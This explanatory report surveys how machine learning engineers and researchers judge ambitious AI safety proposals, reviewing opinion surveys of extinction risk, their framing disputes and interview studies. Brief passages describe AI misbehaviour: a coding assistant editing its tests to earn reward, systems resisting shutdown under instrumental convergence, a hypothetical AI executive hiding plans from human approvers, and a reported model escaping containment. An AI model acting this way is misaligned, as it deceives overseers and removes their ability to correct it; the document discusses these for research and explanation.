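# How working machine learning engineers judge ambitious AI safety proposals, and why it matters

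## Who is judging, and what they are asked to judge

Machine learning is the branch of computing in which a program gets its behaviour from data instead of from rules that a programmer writes. Nearly all of today's artificial intelligence (AI) comes from it. AI safety is the effort to keep such systems from causing serious harm, and much of it concerns systems far more capable than today's. Many of the people who build machine learning systems agree that AI could do great damage and that somebody should work on the problem, but they often think much less of the larger plans that safety researchers have proposed.

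Engineers' opinions matter in practice because the people who train and run a powerful system have to carry out any plan for controlling it, and because a young research field has to recruit from the same people. The doubters may also be right, since engineers know from daily work how methods break. But their experience is with existing systems, and most of the plans concern systems that nobody has yet.

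### The groups

A practitioner is someone who builds, trains or studies machine learning systems for a living and does not mainly work on AI safety. A safety researcher is someone whose main work is preventing serious harm from AI systems, especially future ones. These definitions depend on a person's job rather than their opinions, so a practitioner can be more frightened of AI than a safety researcher is.

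Engineers in ordinary companies are presumably the largest group of practitioners. They build a bank's fraud detector or an online shop's search ranking, often on top of a model that another firm trained. Social scientists have studied them at length, but mostly on subjects other than ambitious safety proposals. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of industry practitioners that appeared between 2019 and August 2025. Of these, 106 used interviews, with 27 participants on average, and only nine of the 161 included anyone from Asia. The studies most often covered testing models for unfairness, explaining their outputs and documenting how teams made them. Such work can show how an engineer handles a biased hiring model, but it is little help in guessing whether the same engineer expects AI to slip out of human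 control.

Academic researchers are easier to find because they publish. They are professors and doctoral students whose careers depend on papers at conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML, the field's main annual meetings. Few of the papers they see there are about safety. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Their keyword and language-model filters marked 2,874 of them, under 3 per cent, as purely about safety. They counted 2,959 as purely about AI ethics, the study of harms such as discrimination that AI systems already cause. Ethics researchers also criticise the AI industry, and many of them have little patience with talk of future catastrophe.

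Another group works at the frontier companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable models. These companies are now large employers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) takes its headcount for 30 September 2026 from the company's registration filing. Practitioners and safety researchers work alongside each other at these companies, and job titles are a poor guide to what each person fears. Jacob Coxon, whose case opens Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), was clearly a practitioner. Coxon spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. In September 2026 Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that the people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

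There are few safety researchers. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a web forum post, puts the field at about 600 full-time technical workers and 500 more in policy, governance and advocacy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. These figures are rough. They come from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and what the post describes as intuitive guesses, and commenters thought the numbers for the big companies were too low. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimated that the people who work on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. Even if the true number is twice the estimate, practitioners outnumber safety researchers many times over.

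The groups partly overlap. A safety researcher at Google DeepMind who publishes at NeurIPS belongs to the frontier staff and, for most purposes, to the academic world as well. A university researcher who studies robustness, meaning whether a model still works when its inputs are odd or hostile, is harder to place. That person does AI safety under what Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) call the Safety Conception, which includes any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Their paper, *What Is AI Safety?*, also argues that safety researchers and their organisations often talk as if the field were narrower. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) argues that the narrower usage may shut out people who care about safety but approach it from another direction.

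Publishing researchers dominate survey samples because conference papers supply their names and usually their email addresses, while no register exists of the engineers who tune models for insurers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), for example, was open to anyone with at least a year of postgraduate experience in a machine learning role, with or without a paper. But most of its 1,090 invitations went to NeurIPS authors, around 100 to doctoral students and roughly 20 to LinkedIn contacts, and one person in ten replied. For *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), Loakman and Lin tried harder to reach industry, recruiting in 2025 through social media and company contacts as well as university mailing lists. They received responses from 69 academics and 33 industry professionals. Most respondents were in Europe, so most of the industry professionals probably were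 too.

Frontier staff are also hard to reach because they face limits on what they can publish, so they appear less often in author lists. Their employers began to restrict publication around 2022, according to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in Transformer, an online publication about AI. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer's reporter that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for anything unflattering.

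### Four terms and the argument they make

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. Suppose a company trains a coding assistant by rewarding it whenever its programs pass their tests. The assistant may learn to write correct programs, or it may learn to edit the tests, which earns the same reward but isn't what anyone wanted. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) objects that the word "alignment" makes the task sound too neat, as if there were two well-defined things to line up. The word leaves open whose intentions count and what to do when they conflict.

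Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. A single system would qualify if it could draft a contract as well as a good lawyer, design a bridge as well as a good engineer, and do similarly well in most other professions. Surveys define the term differently. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* used a definition from Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who defines AGI as AI that is better than the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. An AI that outperformed every living physicist but could not negotiate a lease might meet Bensinger's definition and fail the broader one. Two people who agree about how AI will progress may therefore give different dates for AGI.

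Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of human power over the future. An AI system could cause extinction by helping someone design a pathogen that kills everybody. Humans could lose power if governments and companies handed their armies, power grids and banks to AI systems, one sensible step at a time, and later found that they could no longer overrule those systems. That loss would be existential even though everyone might still be alive and reasonably well fed. A lending model that turns down applicants because of their race does serious harm, but the harm is not existential because people can find the fault and withdraw the model.

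Instrumental convergence is the thesis that systems with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and staying switched on. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's stock example, from 2003, is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. More computing power would help that machine, and it would also help one whose only goal is to cure cancer. Neither could reach its goal if someone unplugged it. A good enough planner would therefore tend to acquire computing power and avoid being unplugged, whatever its goal. The thesis applies only to systems that pursue a goal over a long period and can foresee an interruption, and it is debatable whether ordinary training produces such systems.

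Together, the four terms make up the core argument for worrying about future AI. Developers will build AGI; they may fail to align it; because of instrumental convergence, a misaligned AGI would tend to gather resources and resist correction; and if it succeeded, the result would be an existential catastrophe. A practitioner can reject any of these steps. Someone who thinks AGI is a century away and someone who thinks alignment will turn out to be easy both count as doubters, but for very different reasons.

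### Ambitious proposals and routine work

Much safety work instead addresses a known fault in an existing system, and engineers can measure the results quickly. For example, an engineer might place a second model between a chatbot and its users to block any answer that explains how to make nerve gas. By the end of the week, the engineer can count how many dangerous answers got through and how many harmless ones were blocked, and adjust the filter.

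An ambitious safety proposal is a plan to ensure the safety of AI much more capable than today's, or to change the course of the whole field. One such plan is to inspect a model's inner workings for dangerous aims before release. This is a hope behind mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by working out what its internal parts compute. Another plan is to stop training the largest models for a while. Nobody can decisively test either plan in advance, because the dangerous model that an inspection would need to detect does not exist yet, and a pause would have little effect unless nearly every major developer joined it.

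The same technique can be routine in one proposal and ambitious in another. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards outputs that people rate more highly. Using RLHF to stop a chatbot from insulting customers is routine work, and the raters can recognise an insult. The proposal becomes ambitious when the aim is to control a system whose work is too difficult for any person to check, because the raters can no longer tell a good answer from a merely convincing one. An engineer may use RLHF every day and still have no confidence in it as a plan for controlling such a system.

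### Four judgements

When people argue about whether engineers "take AI safety seriously", they tend to run four judgements together:

- The danger is real.
- It deserves work now.
- This plan would work.
- I would work on it, or use it.

Answering yes to any of these questions does not commit anyone to answering yes to the later ones. People who signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* in 2023 agreed that reducing that risk should be "a global priority". They accepted the danger and the need for work but did not endorse any plan. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, had asked for more in an open letter in March of that year, which called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months. Bristow and colleagues recount that the letter gathered over 30,000 signatories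 and also angered researchers who were working on AI's present harms and thought it gave too much attention to speculative ones. A refusal to sign is hard to interpret, because the person may have thought the danger imaginary, or thought it real but a six-month pause useless.

Suppose an engineer at a mid-sized software firm adapts language models for customer support. She thinks it quite possible that somebody will build systems that people cannot control, and she would welcome public funding for research on the problem now. A safety researcher then describes a plan to her in which a team would trace the internal computations of every powerful model before it goes on sale and certify that none of those computations amounts to a scheme for deceiving its users.

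She does not believe it. Even if the team can account for nine-tenths of what the model computes, she says, a deceptive routine could be in the remaining tenth, and the certificate is supposed to rule that out. The researcher replies that a partial inspection will still catch some bad models, and that the tools are improving. She agrees with both points, but the proposal was to certify good models, which is more ambitious than catching some bad ones.

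She would not use the method at work either, even if it were flawless, because her firm rents its model from a supplier and cannot see inside it, and her manager judges her on response times and resolved complaints. A pollster would take her for a sceptic about AI risk after asking only about the certificate, but for an ally of the safety field after asking only about the danger.

Safety researchers give the same mixture of answers. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and takes extinction risk seriously, has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided", according to Transformer. Researchers can also work on a proposal without much faith in it. The interpretability researchers Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe dryly explained in 2024 why academics were taking up the subject: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza."

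### How safety research grew up elsewhere

Practitioners and safety researchers mostly trained in different places, which may be part of why they argue at cross purposes. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* traces the worry behind safety research to a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that increasingly capable machines might come to dominate people. But the modern study of alignment grew from the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, outside any university. Bostrom, then at Oxford, brought the ideas into academic philosophy.

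The AI safety community had its own institutions. Many of its members came through effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to direct money and effort to where they do the most good. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) describes four channels through which the community's ideas developed and spread: online community-building, AI forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Of these, only research papers would have helped much with a career in a computer science department.

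Most academics regarded all this as "very fringe" until quite recently, the AI professor David Krueger told Transformer. Saphra compared their suspicion to how people feel about somebody "trying to recruit you to their religion". Academics and AI safety advocates did form some ties in the mid-2010s. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) records an open letter for safe and beneficial AI with over 8,000 signatures, the August 2016 opening of computer scientist Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and a January 2017 conference at Asilomar whose principles several thousand AI researchers signed.

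The 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was probably the most important link between the philosophers' fears and engineers' work. It restated those fears as five technical problems, which Roytburg and Miller list. One is reward hacking, as in the coding assistant's trick with the tests. Another is scalable oversight, the problem of human raters who cannot check the work. A practitioner could start on either without having a view about extinction.

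In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues set out a new research agenda for the field and described alignment simply as steering machine learning systems. Hendrycks later explained on the Effective Altruism Forum that they had written for academics, many of whom would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. The field still had no conference of its own that year, according to *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021), though safety workshops had become regular events at NeurIPS and ICML.

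Alignment research was moving into companies. From the early 2010s DeepMind offered people who cared about alignment more resources and prestige than a university could, and OpenAI later did the same. Transformer reports that by 2025 training a frontier model took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars. This cost led researchers who wanted to study the newest models to the companies that built them, or to non-profits such as Redwood Research and Apollo Research, which rely largely on donations from people close to effective altruism.

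A large part of the AI safety field still sits in small organisations that few machine learning practitioners have any reason to visit, and much of its discussion takes place on forums that few of them read. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts about 600 technical workers, of whom 85, or about one in seven, work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. The true share is probably higher, since the count leaves out company staff who work on safety only some of the time. In 2023, Krueger reported asking safety researchers outside academia why they did not publish at machine learning conferences. They told him that they were too busy, that they did not know how to write that sort of paper, and that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them.

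## Opinion surveys of AI researchers

In 2023, one of the two largest surveys of researchers who publish at machine learning conferences found that the median respondent gave advanced AI a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. In the other, run by a different team the following year, about 3 per cent of respondents named existential risk as their greatest worry about AI. Both results can be true of the same people, since someone can give extinction a 5 per cent chance and still worry more about something else. Neither survey covers engineers who do not publish, because both teams invited only people who had published papers.

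### The AI Impacts series

AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, first surveyed authors from NeurIPS and ICML in 2016 and received 352 responses. It repeated the survey in 2022, with 738 respondents from the same two conferences, and in the autumn of 2023, with 2,778 respondents from six conferences and journals. It has also published the 2024 survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The subtitle, "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", suggests that respondents now expect powerful AI sooner.

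*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 wave in detail. The survey's best-known question concerns "high-level machine intelligence", defined as the point at which unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to assume that such machines would exist one day and divide 100 percentage points among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

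The median probability given to the worst outcome was 5 per cent and the mean was 9 per cent, but answers varied widely. About 42 per cent of respondents gave it less than a 5 per cent chance, while 38 per cent gave it at least 10 per cent and one in ten gave it at least 25 per cent. Most respondents (68.3 per cent) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group still gave something like extinction at least a 5 per cent chance.

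The 5 per cent is conditional on high-level machine intelligence arriving. Someone who thinks there is an even chance that it ever will, and a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe if it does, puts only 2.5 per cent on that catastrophe overall. Grace and colleagues also asked each respondent one of three questions that did not assume its arrival. These covered "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which is close to what safety researchers mean by existential risk. The medians were 5 per cent for this outcome from future AI advances, 5 per cent for the same within the next 100 years, and 10 per cent where the cause was human inability to control advanced AI.

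Another set of questions comes closer to what practitioners think of safety research. Grace and colleagues presented a version of the alignment problem by summarising Stuart Russell's argument that a highly capable AI would carry out its instructions to the letter, even if people did not intend the result. Of the respondents, 41 per cent thought this was a very important problem, and another 13 per cent thought it was among the most important in the field. While 57 per cent thought it was harder than other problems in AI, respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today.

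That combination is coherent because a researcher may think a problem is important and difficult but doubt that anyone can make much progress on it before the systems in question exist. The researcher may also think other problems are just as pressing. Grace and colleagues did not ask respondents for their reasons.

Support for safety research in general was much stronger, with 70 per cent wanting society to give it more priority. However, the question used a broad definition that included making models easier to interpret, mathematical verification of AI systems and policy research, as well as work on long-term existential risks. One version of the question also listed reducing bias, and answers to the two versions did not differ significantly. A researcher could therefore answer "more" with fairness or robustness in mind and have no interest in an ambitious safety proposal.

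The 2023 answers also suggest which step in the argument for existential risk respondents doubted. Grace and colleagues listed eleven traits and asked how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems would have each of them in 2043. A large majority, 82.3 per cent, thought it likely or very likely that some systems would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals, as the coding assistant does when it edits its tests. Only one trait, "take actions to attain power", had a median answer below an even chance, and this is the step that instrumental convergence is supposed to supply.

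Grace and colleagues asked 671 AI researchers how far people's concerns about future AI risks came from misunderstandings of AI research, and 55 per cent answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely".

### The University College London survey

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London argue that earlier surveys hid the uncertainty and variety that are normal in a science by asking researchers for predictions. They asked an open question instead: "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

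The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024. Invitations went to researchers with AI papers in an online repository, where company researchers also post their work. Even so, 77 per cent of respondents worked in universities or research organisations. A quarter worked in the United States, 29 per cent in the European Union, 11 per cent in the United Kingdom and 8 per cent in China. The questionnaire was available only in English.

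The response rate depends on what counts as a response. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people and report a rate of 7.6 per cent, which counts the 7,595 who started the survey. Of those invited, 5,318 (5.3 per cent) finished, and the final dataset holds 4,260 usable responses (4.3 per cent). The open question received 3,718 answers (3.7 per cent).

One researcher drew up categories from a sample of those answers, and the team refined them and applied them to the rest by hand. An answer could fall into up to three categories. Malicious use of AI was the most common concern (10.6 per cent), followed by misuse (9.9 per cent), misinformation (8.8 per cent) and the effect on jobs (7.1 per cent). Hype was a concern for 5.1 per cent, alignment and control for 4.0 per cent, and existential risk for 3.4 per cent. The last figure, which O'Donovan and colleagues round to 3 per cent, represents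 about 126 people.

The categories separate fears that a safety researcher would group together. "Disempowerment" (1.0 per cent) includes an answer about humans losing power as AI systems become more capable and more general. The team put "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety" under "safety" (1.6 per cent), and worries about superintelligent or sentient systems under "advanced AI" (2.0 per cent). These three categories, existential risk and alignment add up to 12 per cent, so even on the highest count nearly nine in ten respondents worried most about something else. The true share is between 4 and 12 per cent, depending on how many answers the team placed in more than one of the five categories, and it would include some people whose worry about alignment concerned present-day systems.

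Karanam, who did most of the coding of the responses, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3 per cent "doesn't tell the full story", since a larger group wrote about the control of future AI. Karanam also found that the share was about the same in universities and in industry. Many respondents mentioned "misuse" without saying who would misuse what. Someone who wrote that AI is a powerful tool in the wrong hands might have been thinking of school essays or of engineered viruses.

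Respondents' main worries differed clearly with their expectations about AGI. The UCL team did not define the term, and 51 per cent of respondents agreed that AGI was inevitable while 24 per cent disagreed. Among those who thought it inevitable, 5 per cent worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 per cent of those who did not, and 2 per cent worried most about hype, compared with 10 per cent. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54 per cent of all respondents saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33 per cent saw a rough balance and 9 per cent saw more risks. It adds that they answered before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

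### Why the two results do not conflict

Asking researchers how likely an outcome is measures something different from asking for their main worry. A researcher who thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that advanced AI will one day cause human extinction may well name fake videos as her main worry, because she is almost certain they are already distorting elections in her country. If every researcher were like her, the median estimate of the probability of extinction would be 5 per cent, and nobody would name extinction as their main worry.

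Suppose instead that 3 per cent of researchers are sure that AI will kill everyone and the other 97 per cent think it impossible. The share who name this as their main worry would be 3 per cent, as in the UCL survey, but the median probability would be zero. We can therefore infer almost nothing about the median probability from the share who rank a danger first, or vice versa.

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 of their respondents how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information ranked first, with 86 per cent saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern, followed by the manipulation of public opinion at 79 per cent. The median respondent in the same survey also put the probability of extinction at 5 per cent.

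Researchers who put the chance of extinction from AI at 5 per cent may believe that figure and still worry more about other things. Perhaps extinction should come first, but people do not usually rank their worries by multiplying probability by harm. Many people who think nuclear war quite possible would name their rent first. Still, if respondents worry more about other things, that is some reason to doubt that they all believe the figure. For some, "5 per cent" may be less a considered estimate than a way of saying that they cannot rule extinction out.

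Karanam answers the question in the article's title with "Our survey suggests not". This goes too far, because the UCL survey shows only that few researchers rank existential risk first. Many researchers could still be concerned about it.

### The dispute over framing and sponsorship

How far the 5 per cent figure can be trusted depends partly on framing effects, which are changes in survey answers caused by a question's wording or introduction. Grace and colleagues found large ones in their own data. They asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. Although these sound like nearly the same event, the combined forecast was an even chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116.

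Estimates of the probability of extinction may be even less reliable. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Karger and others in which college graduates estimated the size of existential risks from AI. Those who first saw the odds of some other unlikely events gave far lower estimates, and the answers under different wordings were nearly six orders of magnitude apart, roughly the difference between one in twenty and one in twenty million. Grace and colleagues respond that AI researchers are better with numbers than most graduates, and that respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher figures, so seeing a few examples would probably not lower their estimates much. The second point is weak because people who already fear AI have more reason to think about it, so the correlation does not show that reflection raises the estimate.

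Critics have objected to the surveys' whole approach as well as to particular wordings. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking researchers for the probability of extinction treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They also note that the organisation behind the series has "a focus on existential risk". Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* took up the complaint about framing and discussed effective altruism, whose critics say its preoccupation with speculative futures draws attention away from discrimination, privacy and labour rights.

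Grace answered questions about the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025. Grace points out that everyone who completed the survey was asked about the subject twice, once in the question about long-run outcomes and once in a question about extinction. The survey used four wordings across the sample, and in 2023 the median answer was 5 per cent for three of them and 10 per cent for the other. Grace concludes that the finding is robust.

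This is a good answer to the objection that one unlucky phrase produced the number. It is a weaker answer to O'Donovan and colleagues, because all four wordings mention extinction and ask for a percentage. If asking for a percentage inflates the response, it does so for all four wordings.

The four sets of answers are also inconsistent. Respondents gave a mean probability of 19.4 per cent to extinction from human loss of control over AI, but 16.2 per cent to extinction from AI advances of any kind, which includes loss of control and so cannot be less likely. The same inconsistency appeared in 2022, and AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* suggested that it might be due to chance, because different people answered each question. With the larger groups of 2023 (661 and 1,321 people), chance would produce a gap that size less than one time in a hundred. Perhaps naming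 a mechanism made the danger easier to imagine, or perhaps some people read the question as asking what would happen if humans had already lost control. Either way, the wording changed the mean answer by about three percentage points, which is large compared with the median of 5 per cent.

Strong wording can also lower agreement. In a 2022 survey of researchers in natural-language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text and speech, 36 per cent agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century "on the level of all-out nuclear war". IFLScience reports that some respondents objected to the comparison and said they would have agreed with a milder statement.

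A sponsor's outlook can affect which questions a survey asks and who answers them, but it doesn't change what respondents write. The UCL team has an outlook too. Karanam describes the language of existential risk as "growing out of a niche, Silicon Valley ideology", and O’Donovan and colleagues end by urging policymakers to work on risks of clear public concern rather than speculate about future ones. Each team asked the question that suited its view of the subject, but both published their wording, so readers can take this into account.

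### Who did not answer

Of the people whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023, 15 per cent took the survey. Grace and colleagues correctly argue that this is normal for a large survey of experts, but non-response bias may still skew the results if the people who replied think differently from those who didn't. For example, people who worry about extinction may be more likely to respond than people who find the idea silly.

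How much non-response matters depends on the claim. In the 2023 survey, 57.8 per cent of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5 per cent. If fewer than about 49 per cent of those who did not reply would have done the same, the median for everyone contacted would be below 5 per cent. The two groups would need to differ by only about nine percentage points, and nobody can rule that out.

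It is safe to make the more modest claim that a substantial minority of publishing AI researchers take the possibility of extinction seriously, whatever the exact median estimate. Even if people who ignored the invitation were only half as likely as respondents to put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more, more than a fifth of everyone contacted would still have given an estimate that high.

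The UCL survey is more exposed to self-selection bias, because only about one in 23 invited authors gave usable answers. O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that people who care about such questions were probably more willing to answer. But the direction of the survey's bias is unclear, because the invitation could attract someone angry about copyright as easily as someone frightened of superintelligence.

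### Smaller samples and different experts

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scholarly society, surveyed 475 people for a report published in March 2025. According to a summary by O'Donovan and colleagues, 76 per cent of respondents thought that scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI, and 77 per cent prioritised designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over directly pursuing AGI.

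The question behind the 76 per cent was about only one route to AGI, though people sometimes take the figure as evidence that researchers see no need to worry about AGI. A respondent could think that AGI needs a new idea and also expect somebody to have that idea soon. The answers also predate most of the progress of 2025 and 2026. The 77 per cent is hard to interpret because few people would say they preferred an unacceptable balance of risk and benefit.

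In a 2025 study, Bao and colleagues sorted 2,352 AI scientists by how they perceived AI's risks and benefits. The largest group, 40.9 per cent, expected both to be high, which agrees with the AI Impacts finding that the same person often has both high hopes and serious fears. Only 9.5 per cent were sceptics, compared with 25.3 per cent of the public. O'Donovan and colleagues rate the study as more robust than most.

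Other groups of experts give more alarming numbers. Researchers from MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 international experts to judge 24 risks from AI. According to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), the experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10 per cent probability of catastrophic outcomes between 2025 and 2030. A catastrophe that kills millions falls far short of extinction and should be more likely, so the higher numbers don't make these experts twice as pessimistic as the conference authors.

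In a February 2026 survey of 59 leaders of the AI safety field, the median risk estimate was 25 per cent, five times the usual AI Impacts median. The difference may partly reflect knowledge, since these people have spent years on the arguments, but selection surely contributes too, because a person who thinks the risk negligible is unlikely to devote a career to it. The survey helps measure how far apart the two communities are, but it can't establish which of them is right.

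### Whether opinion has moved

The AI Impacts surveys provide the best evidence of how researchers' opinions have changed, because their questions stayed nearly identical. The 2016 risk figure comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Mean chance of an extremely bad outcome | – | 14% | 9% |
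| Want safety research to have more priority | 49% | 69% | 70% |
| Year by which machines have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |

The forecast date hardly changed in six years, then moved thirteen years earlier in little more than one year, during which OpenAI launched ChatGPT and GPT-4. Grace and colleagues checked whether the jump came from adding four publication venues to the survey in 2023, and found that the addition had no notable effect on opinion.

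Researchers came to expect powerful AI much sooner, but their median estimate of the risk of disaster did not rise. The mean fell from 14 to 9 per cent, though answers to the direct questions about extinction showed no such drop. The mean estimate for extinction from AI advances of any kind was 15.7 per cent in 2022 and 16.2 per cent in 2023. These mixed results do not establish that researchers became less worried.

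Support for safety research rose by 20 percentage points between 2016 and 2022, which is too much for question wording to explain. The rise may have come mainly from new people joining the field rather than from many individuals changing their minds. The median respondent in 2023 had spent five years in the area of AI they had worked in longest, so a large part of that sample had probably not published anything in 2016.

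A survey team has to go back to the same people to tell whether opinions have changed or only the sample has. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey of 296 NeurIPS and ICML authors that included some of the 2016 respondents, apparently the first survey to recontact participants in this way. Its median probability for an extremely bad outcome was 2 per cent, as AI Impacts notes, compared with 5 per cent in the surveys before and after it. This difference may be due entirely to how the surveys defined the machines in question. The 2019 survey asked about machines that could collectively perform almost all economically relevant tasks, while the AI Impacts definition requires them to beat human workers at every task, and less capable machines ought to look less dangerous.

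*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, by Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, also draws on that year's fieldwork, with a sample of 524 authors from the two conferences. It covers researchers' views on how society should govern AI, so it cannot fill the gap in the series on extinction.

More recent evidence comes from a different group, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and forecasters with strong records. In April and May 2026, the institute repeated a question about AI's impact that it had put to the panel in mid-2025. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that both experts and forecasters had raised their expectations of AI's impact. This does not measure fear of AI, since a larger impact could be a beneficial one.

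In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The statement is informative because surveys rarely reach these people, but signatures have no response rate. Employees who didn't sign may have disagreed, feared losing a promotion, or not seen the statement.

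In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. This looks like a turning point, since in 2023 only 34.7 per cent of AI Impacts respondents preferred slower progress, while 38.4 per cent preferred faster. Researchers had new reasons to reconsider. In July 2026, Axios had reported that an OpenAI model broke out of containment and breached Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share models.

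But the two figures come from different questions. Grace and colleagues asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic for humanity's future, and told them to assume that any change of speed would affect all projects equally. A researcher who wanted fast progress in medical imaging but a halt to the largest language models could therefore count as favouring speed in 2023 and restraint in 2026. Readers would need to compare the two surveys' samples and exact wording before treating the difference as a change of opinion. The best test would be to ask the 2023 respondents the same question again, word for word.

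## Interviews and questionnaires that ask for reasons

Most of the large surveys measured how worried researchers are without asking why, but two smaller projects asked for reasons. Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, presented the case for worrying about advanced AI, and argued with many of their answers. Severin Field later used 42 of those interviews to write a questionnaire, which 111 people answered, for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. Both samples consist mainly of academics who publish at machine learning conferences, and both have too few industry engineers to describe that group reliably.

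### Gates's interviews

According to *Interviews*, the project's online archive, Gates picked 92 of the 97 interviewees at random from researchers who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021. The other five were recommended, and Gates (2022), in *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, describes them as generally more senior people who had thought about alignment an unusual amount. However, Gates recalled a response rate of usually under 5 per cent, which tilted the sample towards "friendly, sociable people" who had time to talk or wanted the payment. Doctoral students were the largest group, at 38. Only 21 interviewees worked solely in industry, and 57 worked in the United States.

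Gates (2022) explained the method in a talk at Stanford that June. The invitation didn't mention risks from advanced AI, to avoid attracting people who already cared about them. Each conversation lasted 40 to 60 minutes and began with open questions about the benefits and risks of AI and about the world in fifty years, which most interviewees had never considered.

Gates then asked when, if ever, AGI would arrive, loosely describing it as AI that could replace people in every current job, including a chief executive's. The next question presented the alignment problem as a claim that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The last core question presented the argument for instrumental convergence, which Gates called "instrumental incentives". In the example, an AI chief executive must request human approval for its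 plans in a one-page memo. If a frank memo would get the plans stopped, the system has a reason to leave things out, even though nobody gave it a survival instinct.

Three-quarters of the interviewees said at some point that AGI would arrive, but only 32 per cent of these put it within fifty years. At some point, 55 of the 97 accepted the alignment argument for danger, and the same number accepted the one about instrumental incentives. But 58 rejected the alignment argument at some point, so at least 18 must have both accepted and rejected it within the hour. Many were thinking aloud about a question that was new to them, and some were probably being polite.

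The counts are also rough because one assistant labelled most of the transcripts, nobody systematically checked the labels, and Gates sometimes skipped a question when an interviewee seemed uninterested or frustrated.

### The objections

About a fifth of the interviewees (21) said consistently that AGI would never happen, and another nine said both that it would and that it wouldn't. The most common reason for doubt was that they couldn't see current progress leading to it. Others told Gates that machines could never have creativity or something in human biology, that a mind needs a body, or that researchers would have to understand the brain first. Some expected people to notice the danger and stop in time.

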